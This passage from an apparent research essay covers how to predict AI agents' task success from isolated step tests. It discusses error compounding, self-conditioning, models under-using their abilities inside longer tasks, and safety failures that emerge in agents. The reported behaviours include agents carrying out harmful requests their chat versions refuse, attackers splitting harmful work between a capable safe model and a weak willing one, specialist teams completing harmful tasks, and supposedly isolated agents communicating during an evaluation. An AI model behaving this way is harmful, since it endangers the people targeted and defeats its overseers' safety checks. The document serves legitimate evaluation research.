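- repairing the function, given that test: 95%
- repairing the function anyway, when the model has failed to write such a test: 40%

The last figure allows for agents that skip a milestone, since skipped milestones caused most of the error in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. The evaluator then records a prediction for each tier and tests it on new faults, with one attempt at each. The prediction may miss by up to two standard errors.

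| Tier | Prediction | Allowed error | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill: repair harder functions | 73% | ±6 points on 200 functions | Correct the difficulty ratings or the curve before going further |
| One tool: find the faulty file by searching | 86% | ±5 points on 200 faults | Check whether the queries or the choice of file went wrong, and add the missing cause |
| Short chain: get from the report to a test that triggers the fault | 68% | ±9 points on 100 faults | Measure each step inside the chain, revise the rule and test it on new chains |
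| Full task: get from the report to a repair that passes all tests | 72% | ±9 points on 100 faults | Make no claims about untested tasks, and rely on the measured score for tested ones |

For the single skill, the model repaired 95% of functions rated 2 for difficulty and 88% of those rated 3. An ability of 5 fits both results and predicts 73% at difficulty 4. The search prediction is 0.95 × 0.90, and the chain multiplies that by 0.80. For the full task, the agent must find the file and then repair it by either route:

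0.855 × (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.72

The full task has a higher success rate than the short chain because some agents repair the fault without first writing the test. An evaluator who ignored this route would have predicted 65%. A trial on 100 faults is too small to distinguish 65% from 72% reliably, which would take about 700. It is better to choose faults for which the two rules' predictions differ more, as the engineer did with the larger hole. If the agent can write a triggering test for only 20% of certain faults, the rules predict 16% and 44%, and about 40 faults should be enough to distinguish them.

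Suppose the short chain succeeds only 50% of the time. Lowering the prediction to 50% and moving on would repeat the mistake of the engineer who adjusts the calculation after watching the panel break. The evaluator might instead find in the records that the agent found the right file as often as predicted, but its tests were worse when its history was full of search results. The evaluator could then add the amount of history to the predictive model, predict the results for a new set of chains, and continue only if that prediction was accurate. The evaluator also needs to check the step rates when the overall success rate matches the prediction, because two errors can cancel out.

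The allowed error in the table covers only chance variation in the new tests. In a real evaluation, it should also include the uncertainty in the isolated results. It must still be narrow enough to rule out wrong theories. With ten full tasks, it would be about ±28 points, and almost any theory would pass.

All this takes much more work than running the full task 100 times, so it is worthwhile only if the validated model then predicts results on many tasks that nobody will test.

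A new model may also change the tiers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines a task as agentic if adaptive interaction substantially improves the result, and notes that better models may eventually solve SWE-bench tasks in a single exchange. A model that did so would skip the search and the chain, so a formula built around those steps would no longer describe it.

### Looking for an overload factor

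For a claim that an agent can't do something dangerous, the equivalent of an overload factor would be a test that gives the agent more help than it will have in use, such as more attempts, a larger token budget or a stronger scaffold. If the agent still fails, the claim has some margin. For a claim that an agent is dependable, the test has to be harder instead, for example by requiring the agent to succeed on every one of several attempts.

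The effect of extra attempts is the easiest to calculate. Ten independent attempts multiply a small chance of success by roughly ten, so an agent with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation accounts only for failures due to chance. An agent that fails because its scaffold lacks a web browser may fail a thousand times and then succeed when somebody adds one.

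Milletarì and Kundu report a case in which extra attempts might have served as a margin for the gains from better training. Further training on about 500 business tasks raised a Qwen model's average score on a single attempt by 4 to 15 points, depending on the scenario. But with 20 attempts per task, the original and improved versions solved almost the same share of tasks at least once. Giving the original model 20 attempts would have revealed most of what the improved version could do in one. They warn, though, that a score from repeated attempts neither predicts what a model can do after more training nor sets an upper bound on it.

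An evaluator could use the formula from Ge and colleagues to calculate a margin for scaffolds. If the best known scaffold has an ability 0.8 higher than the one in use, the odds of success rise by a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2. A 10% success rate would become 20%, and a 50% rate would become 69%. This is more sensible than adding the same number of points to every score, but it assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, which the experiments on GAIA and SWE-bench Verified contradict. It also doesn't account for scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

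The size of an AI overload factor has no agreed basis. Engineers who multiply ultimate load by 1.11 can point to measurements of how much wings from one production line vary. Evaluators have no comparable series of scaffolds from which to predict an attacker's future one, and past improvements range from a few points to several dozen. An evaluator can give an agent ten times the attempts or budget, but the number ten would be a convention.

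### Can rules of thumb replace a theory of failure?

The main objection to the whole approach is that there is no accepted theory of how agents fail. In the pyramid above, the evaluator simply chose the steps and decided to multiply them. There are good descriptions of failure, however. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) summarises work by Ritchie and colleagues, who studied records of 12 models on 150 tasks and sorted their failures into tool use, planning, adaptability, groundedness and common sense. This list helps evaluators choose what to test, but it is closer to a list of the ways a panel can break than to a method for calculating the load at which it will break.

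Composite engineers can reply that they had the same problem. None of the 19 theories in the World-Wide Failure Exercise predicted every laminate well, but aircraft still flew. Engineers calibrated the point-stress rule on some holes, checked it on others, and used it within the range they had tested, without having to explain why it worked.

The reply shows that a complete theory isn't necessary, but those engineers could calculate the stress around the hole using well-established physics, and only the condition for failure was a rule of thumb. An evaluator has to guess both what a task demands of an agent and how much the agent can handle.

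Aircraft manufacturers also kept their materials the same, often from one aeroplane to the next. They reused designs too, which is why Airbus could rely on old fatigue tests for a new tail. A frozen copy of an AI model varies less than any batch of carbon fibre, but developers replace their models quickly. The SWE-bench Verified scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 came less than ten months apart.

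Finally, engineers knew when they were leaving the tested range because they could measure the size of a hole in millimetres. Evaluators have no accepted unit for how far a new software fault is from the ones they have tested. Demand scales are an attempt to supply one, but the fall in AUROC from 0.84 to 0.75 on new benchmarks shows that they only partly succeed.

Evaluators might run the pyramid's 600 tests in days, compared with years for a new composite, so they could recalibrate for every new model. This would work if the linking rules stayed the same and only the abilities changed. Burden and colleagues offer some support for that assumption, since they used one layout for 68 agents of unknown design, but those agents were looking for a reward in a simple arena. Nobody has yet shown that a rule for combining skills, fitted to one software agent, correctly predicts its successor's performance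 on full tasks.

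## Whether a step succeeds as often inside a longer task

The prediction for the repair agent multiplied success rates from isolated tests. That works only if the agent searches, tests and repairs as well within a longer task as it does when each step is the whole task. Anyone who calculates an agent's performance from its parts has to assume this or know how much the rates change.

### Small errors over many steps

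Suppose every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before, and the agent never repairs a mistake. It then completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ, and the number of steps it completes half the time is:

*t* = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
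| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

By the same arithmetic, an evaluator can learn little about a longer task from a step test that looks very precise, even if the success rate stays the same throughout. Suppose a model fails 5 of 1,000 isolated steps. Its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 1.16%, so the task length it completes half the time could be anywhere from about 60 to about 430 steps.

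### Keeping a running total

To test whether the rate stays the same, Sinha and colleagues designed a task with very easy steps. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its value, add it to the running total and report the new total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The task required no planning and no outside knowledge.

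The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant per-turn success rate would have to be 95.5% or lower to produce that result. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers checked each turn against the model's own previous total, so an earlier mistake wasn't counted again on later turns.

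The first turn is easier than later ones, however. The total starts at zero, so the first answer is the value of the first word, and the model has nothing to add. Part of the gap between the first turn and the fifteenth therefore comes from this difference in difficulty. A fairer isolated test would start from a total such as 347.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the operations separately. Over long runs, models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and faster when they had to do all three at once. An evaluator who tested only looking up and adding would have missed the main difficulty, which was doing both while keeping track of the total.

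### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The decline could come from the growing length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of errors planted in the history rose, accuracy fell in the largest models too. Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones.

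Their explanation is that language models learn mainly by predicting how a text continues, and a conversation full of wrong totals is most likely to continue with another wrong total. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from the preceding text, which helps when it contains correct examples but hurts when it contains a series of errors. This would explain why increasing model size fixed the problem with length but not the problem with mistakes.

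Reasoning before answering did stop earlier errors from lowering later accuracy, at least in the Qwen3 models trained to reason. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text plausibly. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Its reasoning didn't refer back to its earlier answers.

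Simpler remedies worked less well. Asking the Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped some at first, but the checking filled up their context, and the reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing Gemma3 12B only the most recent turns helped, but this is possible only because the latest total contains everything the model needs.

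*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found the opposite. In its test of nine mostly older models, success fell faster with task length when the history was shortened. Mittal attributes this to the removal of earlier work that the models still needed. The paper deserves some caution, since it projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from a step accuracy of 61%, while 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The disagreement is still plausible, because shortening the history can help by removing old mistakes or hurt by removing results the model still needs.

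Self-conditioning also has less effect on the *p*ᵗ rule than it seems to. If one mistake ruins the task, the task has already failed before that mistake can influence the model. Self-conditioning matters when the first mistake is harmless or repairable, as most of an agent's mistakes are. A useless search query doesn't damage a calendar program, but it might make the next query worse.

Some evidence of this comes from outside the running-total task. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that placing mistakes in the context reduced models' performance by 10–62%, and that the models became more susceptible as the number of turns containing mistakes grew. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures on three agentic benchmarks and estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on an online shopping benchmark and 48% on a set of simulated household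 tasks. These figures are rough, because an agent may repeat a failed action simply for lack of a better option.

### What else is in the context

Scoring each step as a single success or failure can hide which part of it failed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) scored the parts of each step separately. A small model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write how many records it had received so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared in an earlier record, the model had to report a duplicate instead of adding the numbers.

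The count was correct in all 8,000 steps of the basic version, and the model copied and added about as well late in the run as early on. It got worse at recognising duplicates, with the chance of a first error rising from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

The task had become harder by the second half, so the extra errors don't necessarily mean that the agent had become less capable. Codes that repeated after 5 or 40 records caused no more misses in the second half than in the first. The extra errors came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier, gaps that are possible only late in a run, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates. By record 300, there are more earlier codes to confuse with a new one. A test of duplicate recognition with a short list would therefore overestimate success late in the task, even for a model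 whose ability never changed.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record. The count was now wrong in all 20 runs, while copying and adding were hardly affected. Adding a list of the codes seen so far reduced the errors on duplicates, but the count was again wrong in every run. An evaluator who tested the list only on the duplicate check would have approved it.

In a further experiment, Serval changed the count in the model's own answer to one that was ten too high. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to it within two steps. Repeating the true count also prevented errors when the irrelevant text was present. None of 20 runs went wrong, compared with 15 without the reminder and 19 with neutral text of the same length. When the model received only a single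 reminder, after its first error, just four of 15 runs then stayed correct to the end.

These results come from one small model on an artificial task, and reasoning might change them as it did for the running total. They do suggest a practical remedy, which is to have the scaffold keep the count and repeat it to the model. That is easy for a count, but the true state of a half-finished software repair is harder to track.

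### Steps that are harder in isolation

So far the longer task has made steps harder, but sometimes it makes them easier. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studied two puzzles and gave the models the solution strategy for each, so they only had to carry it out. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping, which takes 195 moves with 13 pieces on each side.

They compared having the model write the whole solution in one response with having it make each move in a separate call, where it saw only the current position. Separate calls generally worked better, as one would expect if long histories cause errors. But with separate calls, OpenAI's o4-mini still made the wrong move more than half the time on a few positions. Voting among many attempts didn't help, because most of them had the same mistake.

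Applying the *p*ᵗ rule to an average success rate is also misleading when errors are uneven in this way. Suppose 194 moves succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time. The average success rate is 99.4%, and raising that to the 195th power gives about a 33% chance of solving the puzzle. Multiplying the actual rates gives 8%. If the steps succeed independently, using the average can only overestimate the chance of success, and the error is largest when the difficulty is concentrated in a few steps.

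Pushkin and Abbé found that models did better on the hardest positions when they wrote out the next eight moves instead of one. A bad move can lead to an obvious contradiction two moves later, which gives the model a chance to reconsider. GPT-5.2 could also solve some positions when it reached them partway through a response but not when it started from them. The transport assumption behind the milestone method is false for those positions, because the agent does worse when it starts from the prepared state than when it reaches that state in use.

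They used this finding to build a procedure that, when several attempts at a move disagree, takes votes from longer sequences starting at the current position and the previous one. With 12 pieces on each side, o4-mini solved none of the puzzles one move at a time, 16% with voting on single moves, and 56% with the new procedure.

A correct start also seemed to help, which is a beneficial form of self-conditioning. When GPT-5.2's first move was right, it usually stayed accurate for the rest of the eight moves. Part of this may be a selection effect, because correct starts are more likely in easy parts of the puzzle, where the following moves are probably easy too.

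### Doing the same step less carefully

A model that can do a step may also put less effort into it when the step is only part of a longer task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. As in the building-block approach, they used tests of the parts to predict how well a model should do on the whole task.

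The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. The calculation went as follows:

1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many trials.
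2. Take the true heights from a tower-building run, and add to each one an error drawn from step 1.
3. Pick the two blocks that now appear tallest, and record the true height of a tower made from them.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times to find the average height the model should achieve.

They then expressed the model's actual performance as a share of what it should have achieved, after subtracting the result of choosing blocks at random:

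share of ability used = (actual − random) ÷ (simulated − random)

For example, if random towers average 15 cm, simulated ones 17.3 cm and the model's own 16.8 cm, the share is 1.8 ÷ 2.3, or 78%. A model that measures badly can still score 100% if it measures equally badly in both settings.

Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any.

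If two blocks are 9 cm and 8.5 cm high, a model that measures each one once will mistake the shorter block for the taller one about 34% of the time. Measuring each block nine times reduces the error rate to about 11%.

Context length was not the main reason for the gap. Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the same subtasks one after another in a single conversation, so the history was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they received the full task at once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't close the gap.

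Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a lack of *goal-directedness*, a model's tendency to use its abilities fully towards the goal it has been given. They acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. Whatever the reason, the shortfall matters for composition because the isolated test measured what the model could do with one thing to think about, and the calculation relied on the model taking the same care in the larger task.

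However, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built a chosen arrangement of blocks as well within a larger task as they did separately, even though the researchers disturbed some of their actions and inserted distracting text. The task began with measuring and ended with building, so models may rush preparation more than the final step.

All eight models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models but left them out because they often invented the environment's replies. The closest recent result is in *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), which studied skills, packaged instructions that an agent can call when needed. Models called more skills per task when separate agents carried them out than when one agent did everything in its own growing history. This fits the idea that models do less of the available work as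 a job gets longer, but more calls don't necessarily mean more careful work.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The *p*ᵗ rule also assumes that a mistake is final, which is often wrong for agents. The agent in the calendar example broke the weekly view with its first edit, saw a test fail, and tried again. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, the effective error rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The table shows the effect over 100 steps for an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps tested in isolation.

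| Success rate inside the task | Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, as in the isolated test | None | 37% |
| 97% | None | 5% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% |
| 97% | 80% | 55% |
| 97% | 67% | 37% |

The first and last rows give the same result, so observing the 37% predicted from isolated tests doesn't show that steps succeed as often inside the task as outside it. The agent might be making three times as many mistakes and repairing two-thirds of them. If so, the prediction would fail wherever the agent had no tests to reveal its mistakes.

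Whether an agent can repair a mistake depends heavily on the task. The agent needs some sign of the mistake, a way to undo it, and enough budget left to do so. Software debugging tasks often provide all three, which may be why AISI found that larger budgets helped most where agents could check their own work. An agent keeping a running total gets no sign that the total is wrong, and an email sent to the wrong customer cannot be undone. Even without repair, an agent may reach the goal by a route that skips the failed step, as often happened in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

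### What success curves leave open

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) shows this in a benchmark where current models write code to simulate a chain of physical events. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage chains as on short ones. Its score declined much less with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. But the *p*ᵗ rule predicts a decline even if each step stays equally reliable, so these results don't show whether individual steps became less reliable.

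The shape of the curve doesn't either. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent's chance of failing might be the same in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. The success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer. Later analyses of the same kind of data found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than this predicts, and in 2026 Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

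*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the failure rate measured across many tasks can drop as runs get longer even if the agent doesn't become more reliable. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at each step in half of all tasks and a 95% chance in the other half. About 21% of runs fail in the first ten steps. Of the runs that survive 100 steps, only about 1% fail in the next ten, because almost all of them are on the easier tasks. Zhao also proves that the curves usually fitted to such data are compatible even with an agent that becomes less reliable within each task.

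*Beyond pass@1* (2026) has the same problem. Average success across ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones, and for most of the models the drop was bigger than the *p*ᵗ rule predicted. The paper attributes this to errors that cause further errors. But success then levelled off, at about 51% on long tasks and 52% on very long ones. And if errors cluster in certain runs, more runs are free of errors, which by itself would raise success above the rule's prediction.

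Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the chance of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, an agent should succeed twice in a row on one task as often as it succeeds once on tasks twice as long. Zhao applied this test to repeated runs from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For the five leading models in an older version of the data, two successes in a row were more common than a constant chance of failure would predict, which suggests that the risk rises during a task. In the newer version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the times humans take on the tasks. The pattern could also arise if human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an agent. Zhao concludes that settling whether the risk rises will require experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

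### An experiment on current agents

The findings so far suggest that a step is likely to succeed less often in a longer task than in isolation when the agent has to carry information forward without a reliable record, when its history contains mistakes or distracting text, or when the step is preparation that it can skimp on. The success rate of the whole task is likely to be higher than the product of the step rates when the agent can see its mistakes and undo them, or when later work helps it with a difficult step. Most current agents reason before they act, which may protect them from self-conditioning. But this protection might depend on discarding old reasoning, while OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-3 improved greatly when the software kept that reasoning.

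A good experiment would give the same agent the same step with different histories. Researchers could save the state of the files at many points in long runs, then ask the agent for the next step under each of these conditions:

| What the agent sees before the step | What the change from the previous row measures |
|---|---|
| A short summary, with the step as its only task | Starting point: the isolated test |
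| The same summary, with the step as part of the full task | Loss of care |
| A full history without mistakes | Effect of a longer history |
| The same history with the agent's own mistakes left in, but their effects on the files corrected | Self-conditioning |

The files must be the same in every row, or the researchers would be comparing different steps. To measure repair, they could plant a fault in the files and let the agent continue, with and without tests that would reveal it. They should use versions of each task at several lengths and set the longest aside. If the step rates and repair rates from the shorter versions predict success on the longest, the rates can be combined. The experiment should also cover both agents that keep their old reasoning and agents that discard it.

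This experiment could be done with existing tools, but it would take many runs. If the attempts are independent, detecting a fall in a step's success rate from 90% to 80% would take about 200 attempts in each row, and detecting a fall from 99% to 97% would take about 770. In a task of 100 steps without repair, the fall from 99% to 97% would reduce the chance of success from 37% to 5%.

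## Whether assembled agents fail in ways their parts do not

If a step succeeds less often inside a long task than in isolation, the isolated test overestimates its success rate, and evaluators can improve the estimate by testing the step under realistic conditions. But an assembled agent might also fail even when every part performs as measured. Aircraft engineers face both problems. Testing a dry coupon gives the wrong strength for a damp wing, which engineers can correct by testing a damp one, but they can't use coupon tests to find out whether a stiffener will peel off the skin.

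The difference matters for safety because developers want to claim that a system is safe if every model in it has passed a safety test.

### Refusing in chat, acting in a browser

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and usually test this in chat. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) examined whether the refusals carry over when the same model controls a web browser. They wrote 100 harmful requests, each with a chat version and a browser version that had the same meaning. If the chat version asked for a fraudulent email, for example, the browser version asked the agent to write and send it. They built 40 imitation websites to avoid harming anyone. They also checked that every agent could complete ten harmless tasks, so that they wouldn't mistake incompetence for refusal.

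In a test of eight models from 2024, GPT-4o went along with 12% of direct requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. A high rate was not inevitable, since the agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%. These figures count all attempts, successful or not, and GPT-4o did most of the grading, with some mistakes in both directions.

To find the cause, Kumar and colleagues tested parts of the browser set-up separately. In one test they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests, and in another they gave the models tools, such as one for sending email. The long page made Gemini 1.5 less safe, but otherwise neither change had much effect. An evaluator who added one complication at a time, as engineers do with elements, would therefore have passed GPT-4o. Kumar and colleagues suspect that safety training had included too few agentic situations.

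### Does a refusal in chat predict anything?

Later studies also found agents failing where their models alone did not. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Chiang and colleagues tested a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the model on its own had refused them all.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave each of five open-weight models 384 harmful requests, both in chat and with tools for actions such as transferring money or changing a student's grade. Software compared every tool call with a list of forbidden actions. The last column below is derived from their published figures.

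| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

If refusals in chat carried over to tool use, the third column would be close to zero. Qwen made unsafe calls on 62% of the harmful requests overall, and still on 52% of those it had refused in chat. Command R's low figures aren't reassuring either, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison is limited because the tool versions of the requests named the tool to use, and the models are small or old by 2026 standards.

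*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same problem in six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Sometimes a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final answer. Even when instructed to check that each request was authorised, the models did this 219 times in roughly 4,500 runs. Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because a model that made a forbidden call to open a patient's records but then declined to reveal them would count. The wording of the instructions also changed the share of runs without a forbidden call, by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive.

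Some stronger models fail less often, but they still fail. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures how often an agent refuses a request and later carries it out under continued pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did this in at most 10% of the runs that began with a refusal, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) used requests with images and found that adding tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate of failing to refuse from 13.6% to 18.1%.

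A scaffold can make a model more or less safe, just as it can make it more or less capable. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without scaffolds for scientific work. Under adversarial prompting, GPT-5.5 gave successful harmful answers to 2% of requests on its own and to 60% in each of two scaffolds. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 56% on its own to 36% in one of those scaffolds. Each figure comes from one evaluation of 50 requests, which is too few to interpret small differences, but these differences are large.

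Counting refusals can also exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Luna refused 46% of direct requests on its own and about 9% in a scaffold called DrugAgent, but its rate of harmful answers stayed low, at 2.7% without the scaffold and 1.3% with it. Evaluators therefore need to score an agent's actions as well as its text.

In all these studies, the model itself behaves differently once it is part of an agent. Better tests of the model, with the right tools, instructions and history, could in principle measure this change. The evidence so far therefore mainly shows that chat tests mismeasure how the model behaves in an agent. It doesn't yet show a failure that belongs only to the assembled agent.

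### Two safe models, one unsafe pair

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes such a failure. A person has access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that rarely refuses but can't do the job. They give the capable model only the work that is difficult but harmless in itself, and use the weaker model for the rest. On one set of programming tasks, a pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded about 3%. Dividing the work did not improve results when the same model handled both parts.

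A model can carry out a harmful task alone only if it is both able and willing. A capable but unwilling model and a willing but incapable one therefore both correctly pass a safety test, but the pair has the ability of one and the willingness of the other. To judge the combination, an evaluator needs to know why each model passed, and a verdict of "safe" omits that reason.

The experiment is limited because its models are now old, its tasks were synthetic, and GPT-4 graded the results. Some of the weaker models also weren't safe to begin with. Mistral 7B, for instance, succeeded 24% of the time without help. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because the capable model never has to produce anything harmful. Refusing harmful requests more reliably would therefore not prevent the failure.

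This is a serious problem for the inability arguments that developers use in safety cases. A model that fails one required step might still be useful to an attacker who can use another model for that step. The other model may come from a different company and may not exist until a year after the safety case, so Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations of models for as long as a model is in use.

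### Several agents, one job

Some failures require at least two agents. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) scores whether agents follow rules on sharing information with one another, which don't apply to a single agent. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation.

In other cases, a team does something that the same model usually refuses to do alone. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave the 100 browser requests from Kumar and colleagues to single agents and to teams. The results for GPT-4o were:

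| Arrangement | Harmful tasks completed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 93% |
| Coordinator with one general assistant | 3–5% | 83–93% |
| Coordinator with two to four specialists | 27–38% | 95–98% |
| Four agents without a coordinator, all shown the full task | 7% | 81% |

Each specialist controlled only some of the browser's functions, such as clicking or filling in forms, and received isolated instructions. "Click the second button" looks harmless, so a specialist has little reason to refuse it. Hagag and colleagues think this is why the teams of specialists completed more harmful tasks. Those teams were also the best at harmless tasks, so a developer who compared only capability would have chosen one of the riskier designs.

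With 100 requests, the difference between 10% and 5% could be chance, but the rise to 27% or more is too large to be chance. The effect was much weaker in better-trained models. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement. The riskiest arrangement also depended on the type of task. GPT-4o completed the most harmful coding requests in a chain where each agent passed its output to the next, 42.5% compared with 9.4% alone.

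Single-agent tests also predict a team's capability rather poorly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and computing budget. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70% worse on a planning task whose steps depended on one another. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

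A formula fitted to these results explained only about 37% of the variation in performance on held-out data. Some of its inputs, such as the number of messages and how far errors spread, come from running the team, so it can't predict team performance from single-agent tests alone. As with PACE, choosing the best option was easier than predicting its score, and the formula identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

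*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of teamwork. The study designed every request to be within a single agent's ability, then compared one agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

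In another test, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic. The agents had to find each one an appointment in time and rebook the patient whose slot it took. When all the facts about a patient arrived in one call, a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded 93% of the time, close to the single agent's 97%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the team's rate fell to 57%, while the single agent's fell only to 93%. An evaluator who tested only the simpler version would have concluded that the team was nearly as good as the single agent.

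Lost information was only part of the problem. In the harder version, at least one agent eventually had all the facts for 80% of the patients whom the Opus 5 team failed. Paliskara and colleagues fixed much of this by telling the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. Over both versions, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. Failures of the whole team can therefore sometimes be fixed, but the researchers had to run the team to find them.

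Teams of agents can also be more reliable than their members. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agents can correct one another's mistakes by voting. It still treats the failures of single agents as an essential baseline, because every team is exposed to them.

### What contracts between parts can prove

Franco and Gershenson (2026) claim more generally in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents provably safe on their own can be unsafe together. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent with access to a general-purpose computer, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. This is because an agent could run the dangerous program only if some other program finishes first, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will finish. With limits on memory and running time, an algorithm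 could decide the question, but the calculation would generally be too large to carry out.

These results rule out a universal safety checker, but a proof about a particular system may still be possible, especially if its designers made the system easy to check. Software engineers construct such proofs by *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They give each part a *contract*, which states what the part may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. If the other parts' guarantees make every assumption true, engineers can prove a property of the whole without examining every combination of the parts' behaviours.

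*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds only up to an authorised limit. Suppose a shop wants to ensure that it never refunds more than a customer paid for an order, and uses three parts:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
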